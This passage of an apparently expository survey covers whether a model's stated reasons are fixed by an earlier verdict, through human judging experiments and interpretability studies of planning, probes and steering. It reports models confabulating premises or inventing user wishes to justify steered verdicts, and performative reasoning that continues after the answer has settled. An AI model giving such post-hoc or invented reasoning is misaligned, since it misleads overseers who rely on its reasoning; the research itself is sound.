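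Hutcheson mentions judges of sound judgment whose decisions higher courts hardly ever upheld for the reasons the judges had given. That fits his view that a verdict and the reasons given for it can have separate origins, though a judge might also have reached a verdict through good reasons and explained them badly. Hutcheson's own testimony can't settle which happened, because he concedes that once a judge has decided, the way to the decision "becomes wholly lost to view", so the judge can't reliably report which facts mattered. Legal scholars still disagree about what judicial intuition is. In *Skilful legal judgment and varieties of intuition*, Ralli (2025) distinguishes five varieties and treats intuition as a skill that guides the focus of a judge's work.

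### Evidence that shifts toward the verdict

Hutcheson's description leaves out the possibility that the verdict and the reasons shape each other before either is final. Holyoak and Simon (1999), in *Bidirectional Reasoning in Decision Making by Constraint Satisfaction*, tested this with UCLA students who acted as judges in an invented libel case. Quest, a software company, had gone bankrupt after an investor named Smith posted a negative message about it online, and Quest was suing him. Each side made six arguments in opposing pairs. For example, Quest compared the internet to a newspaper, which is subject to libel law, and Smith compared it to a telephone system, which is not.

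Before the students had heard of the case, they rated the same points on a scale from −5 to 5, in short unrelated questions about other companies and people. Then they read the case, gave a verdict and rated the arguments themselves. The researchers turned the ratings into a score for agreement with Quest. With $n$ for the newspaper rating and $t$ for the telephone rating, the score on the analogies is

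$$Q = \frac{n - t}{2}$$

so a student who gave the newspaper 3 and the telephone −1 scored 2. Averaging such scores over the disputed points gave these results:

| Experiment | Group | Before the case | After the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Decided for Quest | 0.37 | 1.42 |
| First | Decided for Smith | −0.20 | −1.56 |
| Second, one week between ratings | Decided for Quest | −0.34 | 0.94 |
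| Second, one week between ratings | Decided for Smith | −0.30 | −1.03 |
| Third | Read that Smith had a bad history | −0.27 | 0.93 |
| Third | Read that Smith had a good history | 0.01 | −0.71 |

The main analysis of the first experiment covered 48 students, who split almost evenly, with 26 for Quest and 22 for Smith. Yet three quarters of them chose one of the two highest confidence levels. Before the case, both groups had rated both analogies mildly favourably. Afterwards, each group favoured the analogy that supported its verdict, and the correlation between the two ratings went from 0.28 to −0.65. One early rating did predict the verdict, as students who already thought that the law should regulate communication on the internet tended to side with Quest.

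Holyoak and Simon tested whether the ratings moved only after the verdict, as students defended a choice they had already made. In the first experiment, the researchers told 30 of the 54 students to hold back their verdict because another judge was about to decide a related case. While they waited, these students stated a preliminary leaning and rated the arguments. The researchers then said the other decision wouldn't come after all and asked for a final verdict and a last set of ratings. Nearly all of the shift had happened by the interim ratings.

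Holyoak and Simon conclude that the growing agreement among the arguments helps to produce the decision. This conclusion is open to some doubt because the students stated their leaning just before the interim ratings, and some may have decided by then. Six of the 30 later switched sides, which suggests that not all the leanings were firm, but the main analysis excludes those six. *The Redux of Cognitive Consistency Theories* reports later experiments in which, when participants changed their preferred decision, their evaluation of the facts shifted to match.

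Kurt Carlson and Edward Russo tested for the bias while people were still reading the evidence. According to Scientific American's *Tentative Verdicts Distort Jurors' Final Decisions*, they gave 126 students a civil case and 122 a criminal one, and asked them to note as they read which side each piece of evidence supported and which verdict they currently favoured. All of the students had watched a video made for Wisconsin jurors that warned against hasty conclusions, but their tentative leanings still biased how they read new evidence. A press release on Newswise says that prospective jurors showed more bias than the students on nearly every measure.

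In their third experiment, Holyoak and Simon changed the evidence. They gave 32 students a version of the case in which Smith had a history of unscrupulous dealings and another 32 a version in which he had been an honest critic of companies. Quest won 78 per cent of the verdicts in the first group and 28 per cent in the second. The ratings of other points moved as well, including whether the message was true and whether it had caused the bankruptcy. (The shifts on free speech and on the analogies ran in the same direction but were not significant on their own.)

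Smith's history of dishonesty may instead have weakened his factual claims directly, by making him less believable, without any influence from the verdict. Holyoak and Simon fitted statistical models of both explanations to their data. In their preferred model, Smith's history affected the judgment of his motive, the motive affected the verdict, and the verdict affected everything else. This model fitted the data well, and all three versions of the credibility explanation fitted worse. However, the comparison used data from only 64 people, and the preferred model fitted well only after the researchers added a link based on the data. The model also includes only one-way effects, so it can't measure how strongly the arguments and the verdict influenced each other.

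Under the definitions of a planned and a predetermined verdict, these results describe a common middle case. The students' verdicts depended on the evidence, since they changed when Smith was described differently, but the students' view of the evidence also shifted toward their verdicts. *The Coherence Effect* (Simon, Stenstrom and Read, 2015) lists similar shifts in choices between job offers and in financial auditing. If people who are trying to judge fairly do this, finding that a model's reasons lean toward its verdict is not enough to show that the verdict was predetermined.

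Holyoak and Simon also simulated the process with a small network that has one unit for each argument and each verdict. Units that support each other raise each other's activation, units that conflict lower it, and the network updates repeatedly until it settles. In their example, a slight initial dislike of internet regulation was enough to make the network settle on a verdict for Smith, with all the arguments on his side active. On a diffusion model's canvas, the verdict and the reasons can also influence each other over repeated steps. But Holyoak and Simon set the links in their network by hand to show that such a process could produce the shifts, so their simulation is not evidence that a trained diffusion model works this way.

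These experiments needed the early ratings because the students could not reliably recall them later. In the third experiment, the researchers asked the students to recall their original answers about half an hour after giving them. Excluding the question about Smith's motive, students who decided for Smith had originally averaged −0.34 but recalled −0.81, while those who decided for Quest had averaged −0.10 but recalled 0.16. Students' final beliefs predicted their recalled answers better than their original answers did. With a language model, an auditor can collect the early ratings in a separate run, so they aren't in the model's context when it decides the case. Holyoak and Simon's students gave both sets of ratings themselves, and answering the first set may have affected how they read the case.

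## Evidence that left-to-right models plan ahead

A left-to-right model can't write its last word first, so if it plans an ending early, the only sign is in its activations, the numbers its layers compute for each token. Most of the evidence comes from rhymes, because researchers can easily tell in advance where the rhyming word will appear and what it must rhyme with.

### How Anthropic found "rabbit" before the line began

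The experiment with "rabbit" and "habit" described earlier comes from *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025). Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, received the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" and continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The researchers expected the model to improvise, writing a sensible line and choosing a rhyme only at the last word.

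Single neurons are hard to interpret because most respond to several unrelated things. The researchers therefore trained a substitute network, called a cross-layer transcoder, to reproduce the output of Claude's neurons with 30 million "features", few of which are active at once. They labelled each feature by looking at texts that activate it. One feature, for example, responds to the word "green" in many contexts, even when it is misspelled.

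They then drew an attribution graph, which shows which features raised an output word's probability, which features activated those, and so on. The graph for "rabbit" led back to the newline token at the end of the first line, where features for the sound of "grab it" had activated the features for both candidate words.

The graph describes the substitute network, which copies Claude imperfectly, so the researchers treated it as a hypothesis and tested it by steering Claude itself. Steering means adding or subtracting a chosen direction in a model's activations to see whether the output changes. When they suppressed "rabbit", Claude wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit". When they suppressed both candidates and added "green", the last word changed only if they intervened at the newline. The "rabbit" features had also made the word "like" more probable by activating features for comparisons,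 and suppressing "rabbit" removed the comparison from the line.

In 25 randomly chosen poems, the researchers added features for "rabbit" or "green", and the line ended in the matching word 70 per cent of the time. This is good evidence that Claude can plan a rhyme, but not that it always does. The researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, and they can't say whether Claude improvised the rest or the transcoder lacked the right features. They estimate that their graphs give satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try.

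### Two criteria for planning

Nainani and colleagues turned this example into a general test. They worked with Gemma-2-2B, an open Google model with 2 billion parameters, and used sparse autoencoders, another kind of network that splits activations into features. Each feature has a direction $w$ in the space of activations. Let $y_n$ be the token that the model is about to predict and $y_m$ a later one. A feature at an earlier position $t$ counts as planning for $y_m$ if it meets two criteria:

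1. **Future-token encoding.** When the researchers pass $w$ through the model's output layer, which turns activations into scores for words, $y_m$ is among the highest-scoring tokens.
2. **Precursor influence.** When they replace the activation $h_t$ with $h_t - \alpha w$, for some positive number $\alpha$, and let the model write on from there, $y_n$ changes, at least one token between $y_n$ and $y_m$ changes, and $y_m$ disappears from the output.

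Claude's couplet shows why the choice of $y_n$ matters. If $y_n$ is "like" and $y_m$ is "rabbit", suppressing "rabbit" at the newline meets all three criteria. If $y_n$ is "His" instead, the second criterion fails, because the line still begins with "His hunger was".

Testing every feature separately would take too long. Gemma-2-2B has 26 layers with about 16,000 features each, so a text of 100 tokens would need some 42 million tests. The researchers narrow the search in stages:

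1. They find the smallest set of features that recovers at least 60 per cent of the model's prediction for $y_n$ when they switch off all the others. This usually leaves 20,000 to 30,000 combinations of feature and position.
2. They keep those that point to a token appearing later in the finished text, and group those that point to the same token from the same layer and position. A group has about 50 members on average.
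3. They suppress each group as a whole and check for precursor influence.
4. In the groups that pass, they work backwards to find the earliest feature whose removal still deletes the future token.
5. They check whether the remaining features affect $y_m$ when it is the very next token.

Features that meet both criteria count as "planning". Those that point to a future token but affect it only just before the model writes it count as "improvisation", and those that point to no future token count as "neither". The fourth category, "can't say", applies when the future token is already in the prompt, because the feature might just reflect that the model has read it. It also applies when suppressing the feature turns the output into nonsense, because the expected word then disappears along with everything else. For example, weakening a minus sign made Gemma print line after line of quotation marks.

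Given the carrot line, Gemma-2-2B wrote "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." No feature met both criteria. The features for "habit" affected the output only at the last word, where cues from the rhyme sound combined with the idea of compulsion in "had to grab". Both Claude and Gemma completed the couplet, but only Claude showed signs of planning.

The researchers also applied the test to 60 short programming tasks that Gemma had solved. One task was to sort pairs of school subjects and marks by mark, and Gemma wrote `sorted(marks, key=lambda x: x[1])`. Just before it wrote the comma, a feature already pointed to the "1" near the end. When the researchers suppressed that feature, Gemma closed the bracket after `marks`, which would sort the list by subject.

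The pipeline could label 24 of the 60 tasks, 13 as planning and 11 as improvisation. Gemma switched between the two on similar tasks and even from one token to the next. An earlier version of the model, not yet trained to follow instructions, solved all 11 improvised tasks but only 7 of the 13 planned ones. In one failure, it had features for the "2" in the correct formula and for a minus sign in a wrong one. It produced the correct formula once the researchers suppressed the minus-sign feature, so a model can hold competing plans and follow the wrong one.

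Since 36 tasks received no label, these counts don't measure how often Gemma plans. The first criterion also suits some verdicts better than others. "False" is a single token that a feature can point to, but a model could phrase a loan rejection in dozens of ways.

### Forward planning and backward planning

*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) distinguishes forward planning, in which a model prepares a word it will write later, from backward planning, in which it prepares the text that leads to that word. The paper requires both, because a model can plan forward without planning backward. For example, a model that reads "The capital of Texas" already represents "Austin". Suppressing that representation may stop it from writing "Austin" later, which would make this forward planning. But the next word is "is" whatever the capital is, so there is no backward planning.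 In a post-hoc justification, the reasons are the text that leads to the verdict, so an auditor would look for backward planning.

The choice between "a" and "an" is a small test of backward planning, because the article has to fit a word that the model hasn't written yet. *How Do Language Models Represent and Use Phonological Information for Allomorph Selection?* (2026) reports that the model's activations when it chooses the article are enough to predict the word that follows. In the best layers, that word was among the top five predictions about 90 per cent of the time.

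Hanna and Ameisen tested whether models use forecasts of later words to choose earlier ones. They gave Qwen-3 models of different sizes prompts such as "Someone who handles financial records is", which calls for "an accountant". The smallest models always chose "a", while the 14-billion-parameter model chose "an" in more than 80 per cent of the cases that needed it. Switching off the features for the planned word made "an" less likely where the models had correctly chosen it, and multiplying those features by five made "an" much more likely where they had wrongly chosen "a". Neither change had much effect when "a" was correct, probably because the models choose "a" by default.

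Hanna and Ameisen got a different result for couplets. At the end of the first line, they suppressed the features for the original rhyme and strengthened those for another. The larger models then ended on the new rhyme about 40 per cent of the time, while the largest ordinarily rhymed about 60 per cent of the time. The words before the rhyme also changed, but they led up to the new rhyme no better than the old ones did. The models planned forward but showed little backward planning, except for a few features that helped produce short phrases such as "in the night".

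### Rhyme and question answering in 23 models

Transcoders are expensive to train, which limits how many models researchers can compare. Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the Plan?*, used a simpler method on 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They had another model write 105 first lines for each of ten rhymes and set aside 20 of each for testing. To steer from "-ing" to "-ight", they averaged the activations at one token over the 85 training lines for each rhyme and took the difference:

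$$s = 1.5\,\left(\bar{h}_{\text{-ight}} - \bar{h}_{\text{-ing}}\right)$$

Steering added $s$ to a single token, either the last word of the first line or the newline after it. After a first line ending in "a bird's wing", Gemma2 9B normally wrote "Soaring above where true joy will sing". With steering, it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

To test backward planning, the researchers deleted the first line of each couplet and the last word of the second, then had the model supply a new last word. With the first line gone, if the model still completed "Soaring above bathed in a golden" with "-ight" words more often than chance, the remaining words of the second line must have made that rhyme more likely. All 23 models scored above chance on their ordinary couplets. In steered couplets, the models supplied the new rhyme about as often as they supplied the original rhyme in ordinary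 ones.

This seems to conflict with Hanna and Ameisen's result, since both studies include Qwen-3 models. One possible reason is that Hanna and Ameisen left the first line in place. The model could then get the rhyme from that line, which would hide a small contribution from the words in between.

Maar and colleagues repeated the test with questions whose answers need different articles, such as "an eye" and "a heart". In all 23 models, steering at the question mark changed both the answer and the article before it. They conclude that implicit planning is universal, even in models with 1 billion parameters.

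How far the rhyme results support this depends on where the steering works. Steering at the last word of the first line affected every model, but steering at the newline had a strong effect only on Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B. Steering the word "wing" may just make the model treat the first line as if it had ended in "light", in which case it needn't have stored a plan for the next line. The words before the rhyme would still adapt to it, so the result shows some looking ahead, but not that the model has chosen its ending by the time the second line begins.

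### A rhyme that is readable but not used

In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) compared the information a model's activations contain with the information the model uses. They tested 14 models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families, the largest with 70 billion parameters.

They first trained probes, simple classifiers that read a property from activations, to predict the rhyming word. They used 1,000 couplets for training and 200 for testing. The rhyming word came about eight tokens after the newline on average. In ordinary text, probes predicted a word at that distance no better than word frequencies did. In couplets, the probes did much better at the newline, and better there than at the first word of the new line. For Gemma-3, this advantage grew from 11 percentage points in the smallest model to 38 in the largest. In the other two families, it was clear only in the largest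 models.

The researchers then used activation patching, which copies activations from one run into another. They ran a model on a line ending in "a sudden sense of fear", saved the activations at one token, and inserted them into a run on the same line ending in "fright" instead. If the model then wrote a line that rhymed with "fear", such as "and hoped that someone would appear", the copied activations had affected the rhyme. The table gives the percentage of lines that took the rhyme of the line the activations came from when they patched all layers at once.

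| Model | Patched at the last word | Patched at the newline |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76 | 1 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90 | 0 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85 | 67 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75 | 2 |

Patching the newline had an effect above 7 per cent only in Gemma-3-27B. The other models used information from the earlier rhyme word when they needed it, even when a probe could read the coming rhyme at the newline. In Gemma-3-27B, patching the rhyme word stopped working around layer 30, just as patching the newline began to work. The effect at the newline peaked at 63 per cent in layer 33. Ma and Rui traced this effect to five attention heads, which are components that move information between tokens. Routing the other rhyme to the newline through only these heads changed 57 per cent of lines.

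The patching used only five pairs of prompts, so the percentages are uncertain (the 95 per cent interval for the peak is 48 to 78). But the contrast with the other models is much too large for the small sample to explain. Steering showed the same pattern in the largest model of each family.

Hanna and Ameisen explain why a probe that can read a future word does not prove that the model planned it. A model that always outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on does not need to plan, but its future tokens are predictable, so a probe could probably read many of them. The same caution applies to probes that read a whole verdict.

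### Computing for the future, or being useful later anyway

Language models are trained to predict the next token, so it isn't obvious why their activations should contain information about later ones. Wu and colleagues tested the two explanations introduced earlier, pre-caching and breadcrumbs, by changing how models learn. Normally, training uses the error at a late token to adjust the computations at the earlier tokens it drew on, which could teach a model to prepare for later tokens. "Myopic" training blocks that signal. Later tokens can still use earlier activations, but training adjusts the computations at each token using only the error in predicting the next one. If a myopic model does nearly as well as a normal one, breadcrumbs are enough to explain the normal model's performance.

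They first built a task that rewards preparation. The model reads a random number $x_n$ and a switch $z_n$, which is 0 or 1, and has to output

$$y_n = z_n \sum_{i=1}^{10} \sin(10\,x_{n-i}) + (1 - z_n)\,x_n$$

The sine of the current number is not needed for the current output but may be needed for the next ten. Computing each sine once, when the number arrives, is easiest, and normal models learned to do this. With the switch on 30 per cent of the time, their error was 0.003, compared with 1.03 for myopic models and 1.26 for a model that always answers zero.

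On ordinary text, the difference was small. A GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters reached a loss (a measure of prediction error) of 3.28 with normal training and 3.40 with myopic training. A version that couldn't use earlier tokens had a loss of 5.33, so most of the benefit of earlier computation came without any training to prepare for later tokens. The gap between normal and myopic training grew with size across Pythia models of up to 2.8 billion parameters, so the GPT-2 result may understate pre-caching in today's much larger models.

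*Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn, 2026) adds a third explanation, circuit sharing. A model uses the same weights at every position, so a feature it learns for use at one position can also appear where it has no use. For tiny models trained on children's stories, the loss was 2.53 with normal training and 3.29 with myopic training. This gap is larger than the one Wu and colleagues found, but the texts and models differ too much for a direct comparison.

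They also examined individual features in Gemma 2. They removed a feature at position $i$ and measured how much each later prediction changed, writing $d_j$ for the change in the prediction of token $j$. The ratio

$$Q = \frac{\sum_{j > i+1} d_j}{d_{i+1}}$$

is high when a feature matters mostly for tokens after the next one. If pre-caching explained why future words are readable, the features that help most in predicting words up to five tokens ahead should have a high $Q$. Rofin and colleagues found a negative correlation, which they regard as strong evidence for breadcrumbs. But this is a tendency across many features in general text, and a few planning features like the one for "rabbit" could exist without changing it.

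Pre-caching and breadcrumbs are explanations of why a model learned a feature, while precursor influence concerns what the feature does in a particular run. A model might have learned a feature for "false" only because it helps predict the next word, and the feature could still push the whole justification towards that verdict. An auditor would want to know about that influence regardless of why the model learned the feature.

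### How far ahead the signal reaches

In ordinary text and written reasoning, a model's activations carry detailed information about only the next few tokens. *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (2026) applied probes to chains of thought and found that their top five guesses included the correct token more than half the time for the next two tokens, but not for later ones. Activations at the start of the reasoning also predicted its length poorly on some tasks, such as commonsense questions, which suggests that the model had no precise plan for the whole chain.

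Topics can be read from a model's activations further ahead than exact words can. In *Parascopes*, Pochinkov, Volkova and colleagues (2025) took a small Llama model's activations at a paragraph break and inserted them into a copy of the model with an almost blank prompt. The copy's paragraph had an average similarity of 0.43 to the real next paragraph, where 1 means identical. The average was 0.20 without the activations, and 0.50 when the copy received the first five tokens of the real paragraph instead. In Gemma-2-9B, across 20 pairs of topics, the average similarity to the second topic was 0.12 just before the break and 0.48 at the break. Much of the information about the next paragraph thus appeared only when the model was about to start it.

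Pochinkov and colleagues define planning as the ability to decode future content, so their results would count only as forecasts under the stricter criteria. They warn that a powerful enough probe may infer a plan that isn't there.

Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Planning in Language Models*, avoid training a probe for each property. They compress the activations from a stretch of text into one of a limited number of codes, then calculate how much the code $A$ for one stretch reveals about the code $B$ for another:

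$$I(A;B) = \sum_{a,b} p(a,b)\,\log\frac{p(a,b)}{p(a)\,p(b)}$$

Mutual information between the codes is zero when they are independent. The activations before the output contained information about more distant tokens when a task required looking further ahead, but this information was concentrated near the next token when local grammar was enough. The activations also contained information about correct continuations that the models didn't use, much as Claude had both "rabbit" and "habit" available. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues compare values only within one experiment, and the method describes averages over many texts, so it can't show whether a model planned a particular reply.

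A short justification that has to end in "Verdict: true" or "Verdict: false" may be closer to a couplet than to ordinary prose, because the format fixes the position of the important word. The short planning horizons found in general text are therefore weak evidence that a model hasn't chosen its verdict early.

### When "later" means a later denoising step

A left-to-right model generates tokens in the order they appear in the text. In the bat reply, "false" is to the right of "eyes" but settled two steps earlier, so the network could already read it on the canvas while filling in "eyes". A feature for "false" that was active at that step would therefore match a word already written, even though its position would suggest a future token.

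The criteria therefore need to use commitment times. Let $c_i$ be the commitment time of position $i$. At step $k$, the token at position $i$ is a future token if $c_i > k$, wherever it stands. An auditor can know $c_i$ only after the run, but Nainani and colleagues' criteria also require the finished text. The two criteria then become:

1. **Future-token encoding.** At step $k$, a feature somewhere on the canvas points to a token that settles after step $k$.
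2. **Precursor influence.** The auditor suppresses the feature at step $k$ and reruns the remaining steps with the same random draws. This changes a token that settles in the next step and another that settles between then and the future token, and it removes the future token from the final text.

The first criterion becomes very easy to meet without a probe, because the model's predictions at each step include the leading candidate for the verdict. The second becomes harder to apply when tokens settle in the same step, and if the verdict settles in step 1, the auditor has no earlier steps in which to look for its influence.

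The newline test is also harder to interpret in a diffusion model, where a probe at "eyes" might succeed only because the network has copied "false" from the end of the canvas. Such copying can't happen in a left-to-right model, because the second line doesn't exist yet when the model processes the newline. In a diffusion model, a probe result is informative about a hidden plan only if it comes from a step before "false" appears at the end of the canvas.

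Once "false" is on the canvas, the auditor can change the word itself instead of an internal feature. Internal features matter mainly before then, while the verdict position still holds a mask or a random word. Whether probes and steering work in diffusion models at that stage is a separate question.

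## Verdicts fixed before the written reasoning in left-to-right models

The rhyme experiments looked for one word a few tokens ahead. When a model reasons in writing, its verdict may come hundreds of tokens later, but a probe for a yes-or-no verdict only has to distinguish two values. To test whether the verdict is already fixed before the model writes any reasons, researchers can apply the probe at the last token before the reasoning.

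### A probe at the last token before the reasoning

Cox and colleagues tested two Gemma 2 models and three Qwen 2.5 models, with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. The models had to judge whether a sentence contains an anachronism (for example, Ralph speaks into his iPhone during the bombardment of Iwo Jima), whether a statement follows from a few premises, whether an action is socially acceptable, and whether a sentence about sport is plausible. Each prompt ended with "Let's think step by step:", and the researchers recorded the activations at the colon, before the models wrote any reasoning.

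They sorted 500 training questions by the answer the model eventually gave, averaged the activations in each group, and subtracted one average from the other:

$$w = \bar{x}_{\text{yes}} - \bar{x}_{\text{no}}$$

This is a difference-of-means probe. For a new question with activations $x$, its score is the cosine of the angle between $x$ and $w$:

$$s = \frac{x \cdot w}{\lVert x \rVert \, \lVert w \rVert}$$

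Suppose activations had two numbers instead of thousands, and the averages were (3, 1) for "yes" and (1, 3) for "no". Then $w$ is (2, −2). A question with activations (4, 1) scores 0.51 and one with (1, 2) scores −0.32, so the probe ranks the first as more likely to be a "yes". The researchers shuffled which option was (A) and which was (B), so the probe couldn't succeed by detecting a preference for a letter.

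They measured success by AUC (area under the ROC curve), the probability that a randomly chosen "yes" run scores higher than a randomly chosen "no" run. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. On 500 test questions per task, AUC was above 0.9 for 14 of the 20 combinations of model and task. The last column shows the effect of written reasoning on accuracy, averaged over the five models.

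| Task | AUC, lowest to highest | Change in accuracy with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Anachronisms | 0.988 to 1.000 | +1.2 points |
| Social acceptability | 0.993 to 0.998 | −0.2 points |
| Sports | 0.808 to 0.961 | +9.4 points |
| Logical deduction | 0.688 to 0.878 | +9.7 points |

Cox and colleagues conclude that the models have usually settled on an answer before reasoning, except on logical deduction, where they reach it as they write. The figures only roughly support this. Reasoning helped almost as much on sports as on logical deduction, although most probes did well on sports. Gemma 2 9B gained 24 points from reasoning on logical deduction, more than any other model, yet it also had the best probe for that task. On sports its probe reached 0.956, but 52 per cent of its correct answers flipped when the researchers replaced the reasoning with an ellipsis. A probe can therefore predict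 a verdict accurately at the colon even when that verdict still depends on what the model writes next.

As with the myth about bats, the probe may be detecting something the model represents just to understand the question, here that the iPhone is out of place. When Cox and colleagues passed the probe directions through the output layer, they found general concepts such as "impossible" among the top words for anachronisms, though many of the top words for the smaller Gemma model look like noise. The researchers think the probes detect concepts that determine the answer in context, not a separate record of the answer.

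### Steering towards the other verdict

To test whether $w$ affects the verdict, the researchers added it to the activations at every token the model wrote:

$$x'_t = x_t + \alpha w$$

They tried values of $\alpha$ up to 20 in both directions, on questions the model had answered correctly. For comparison, they steered equally hard in random directions orthogonal to $w$. Strong steering in any direction can damage a model until it guesses, and guessing flips half of all yes-or-no answers. Random steering leveled off at about half. Steering along $w$ flipped more answers for every model and task, and the advantage was largest in Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 2.5 7B, mainly because random steering flipped fewer answers in these larger models.

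The reasoning often changed as well. One steered model justified answering "yes" to a sports question by stating that Lionel Messi is a basketball player. Cox and colleagues call this confabulation, where the conclusion follows from a false premise. In non-entailment, the premises are true but don't support the conclusion. For example, one model noted that limes were the cheapest fruit on a stand, then judged the statement "Limes is the cheapest" implausible.

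Another language model, GPT-5-mini, sorted the flipped cases. In a sample of 200, it found 47 confabulations, 40 cases of non-entailment and 108 with both faults, and mistakenly labelled the other five as sound. When it sorted the same sample again, 81.5 per cent of the labels stayed the same. Cases with both faults became more common as the push grew stronger, so some of the flips probably come from damage.

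Confabulation is evidence that damage is not the whole explanation, because a badly damaged model would rarely invent premises that fit its new verdict. But the invented premise may have caused the verdict. If steering made the model treat Messi as a basketball player, "yes" would follow by ordinary reasoning. In the lime case, the written reasons cannot have caused the new verdict, because they still supported the old one. However, the researchers were still adding $w$ when the model wrote its answer, which may have changed the answer token directly. They acknowledge this and suggest that future work stop adding $w$ before the final phrase.

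### Decisions about using a tool

Cox and colleagues had less success with GPT-OSS 20B, a reasoning model trained to work through problems at length before answering. Their probe for this model exceeded 0.9 only on anachronisms, and even then steering flipped barely more answers than random pushes did.

Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, had better results with two other reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B. The models had to decide whether to call a tool, such as a weather service, or reply without one. Just before the first reasoning token, a probe predicted this decision with an AUC above 0.9 for both models on two benchmarks, When2Call and BFCL. The probe did worse about 5 per cent of the way into the reasoning, then recovered. Its prediction before the reasoning matched its prediction at the end in more than 80 per cent of cases.

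They built a steering direction as Cox and colleagues did, and added it both while the model read the prompt and while it wrote. They report flip rates of 7 to 79 per cent overall. The percentages below are for the strongest steering with reasoning switched on, each based on 100 examples.

| Model | Benchmark | Tool call suppressed | Tool call induced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | When2Call | 49 | 62 |
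| Qwen3-4B | BFCL | 26 | 53 |
| GLM-Z1-9B | When2Call | 11 | 21 |
| GLM-Z1-9B | BFCL | 58 | 79 |

A direction of similar size from an unrelated true-or-false task flipped no decisions, so general damage is an unlikely explanation.

In one example, a user typed "play baby Shark" when the only available tool set the volume. Qwen3-4B normally replied that it couldn't play the song. Under steering, it wrote that the user might want the volume function, and set the volume to 100. In another example, a user wanted a unisex salon in Pleasanton. The model normally searched for one at once, but when the researchers suppressed the tool call, it wrote about whether the city name needed a state, then requested more details from the user.

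Two other language models compared the steered reasoning with the original. They agreed on 58 of the When2Call cases in which steering had induced a tool call in Qwen3-4B, and in 53 of these they found that the model had invented facts, settings or user wishes to support the call. This is good evidence that a verdict imposed by steering can shape the reasons a model gives for it.

The reasoning may also have helped to produce the flips. With reasoning switched off, the same push induced tool calls in only 29 per cent of Qwen3-4B's When2Call cases, down from 62. If the decision had been final before the reasoning began, switching the reasoning off should have made little difference. (A longer text also exposes the model to the push at more tokens, which could account for some of the gap.)

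### Reasoning that continues after the answer has settled

A verdict can also settle partway through the reasoning. To find out when, Boppana and colleagues cut off the reasoning of two large models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B, at successive points and tried to predict the final letter of a multiple-choice answer in three ways:

- **Attention probe.** This probe reads the activations of all the tokens so far and learns which ones to weight most. Simple probes on single tokens performed near chance.
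- **Forced answer.** The researchers stop the reasoning, ask the model to answer immediately, and compare the probabilities of the four letters.
- **Text monitor.** Another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, reads the reasoning so far and names the answer it has reached, or replies "N/A" if it hasn't reached one.

The researchers call reasoning performative when a model is already strongly confident of its final answer but keeps writing as if it were still deciding. Then the probe and the forced answer should be accurate well before the text monitor is. The researchers measured how fast each method's accuracy rose during the reasoning and took the difference between the monitor's rate and each of the other two. A difference near zero means that the two accuracies rose at about the same rate.

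| Model | Method compared with the monitor | MMLU-Redux | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | Probe | 0.417 | 0.012 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Forced answer | 0.505 | 0.010 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | Probe | 0.435 | 0.227 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | Forced answer | 0.334 | 0.185 |

DeepSeek-R1's reasoning was largely performative on MMLU-Redux, whose exam questions mostly require recall, but hardly at all on GPQA-Diamond, whose graduate-level science questions take several steps. The contrast was much weaker in GPT-OSS. The comparison between the probe and the monitor favours the probe, because it always gives a letter, while the monitor can answer "N/A", which scores zero. Some of the gap between them therefore comes from the monitor's "N/A" answers.

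On a question about the term "New World Order", the probe assigned a probability of more than 90 per cent to DeepSeek-R1's eventual answer from the first step, yet the model wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times. On a question about Python, the probe at first predicted an answer that was correct for Python 2. At step 38 the model wrote that the question was about Python 3, and both its reasoning and the probe's prediction changed. Backtracking and similar moments occurred 0.020 times per step in runs where the probe stayed above 90 per cent, and 0.045 times per step in other runs, so they usually accompany real uncertainty.

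The "New World Order" run shows that the model had a verdict early, but not that the verdict shaped its reasoning. The model repeatedly went over all the options, which would be unexpected in text written to defend one of them.

*Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) used forced answers to locate the step where the final answer becomes nearly certain. The change often happened within a single step, and in some settings up to 87 per cent of the reasoning came after it. These later steps were mostly hedging and rechecking. Altering numbers in the earlier steps affected the answer, so this kind of reasoning is only partly post-hoc. The position of the boundary depended more on the model family than on task difficulty, which is hard to reconcile with the contrast in DeepSeek-R1. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) found the same kind of mismatch in nine open models on seven benchmarks.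 The most common form was again reasoning that continued after the answer had settled.

### A decision that forms late

In *Why2Speak*, Mendi and Bent (2026) had Qwen3-8B follow a group conversation and decide whether to speak or stay silent. Their probes couldn't reliably predict this decision in advance. Before the reasoning, a probe reached an AUC of 0.664, while a classifier that used only word frequencies in the conversation reached 0.631, so the activations added little. The probe's AUC stayed between 0.64 and 0.68 through the first three quarters of the reasoning, then reached 0.976 at the end.

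The researchers also trained a version of the model to give its decision directly, without reasoning. A probe on the same part of the prompt scored 0.997 for this version, so the method could detect an early decision when there was one.

Mendi and Bent point out that the high score at the end of the reasoning may come partly from text the model had just written. The flat scores before that point are more informative, though they come from 196 examples and from shorter, reconstructed conversations. In full conversations, the probe detected a modest early signal beyond what the words alone provided. The word-frequency comparison would also be useful for the anachronism task, since "iPhone" and "Iwo Jima" appearing in one sentence may be enough to predict the verdict without activations.

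### Leaning, difficulty or commitment

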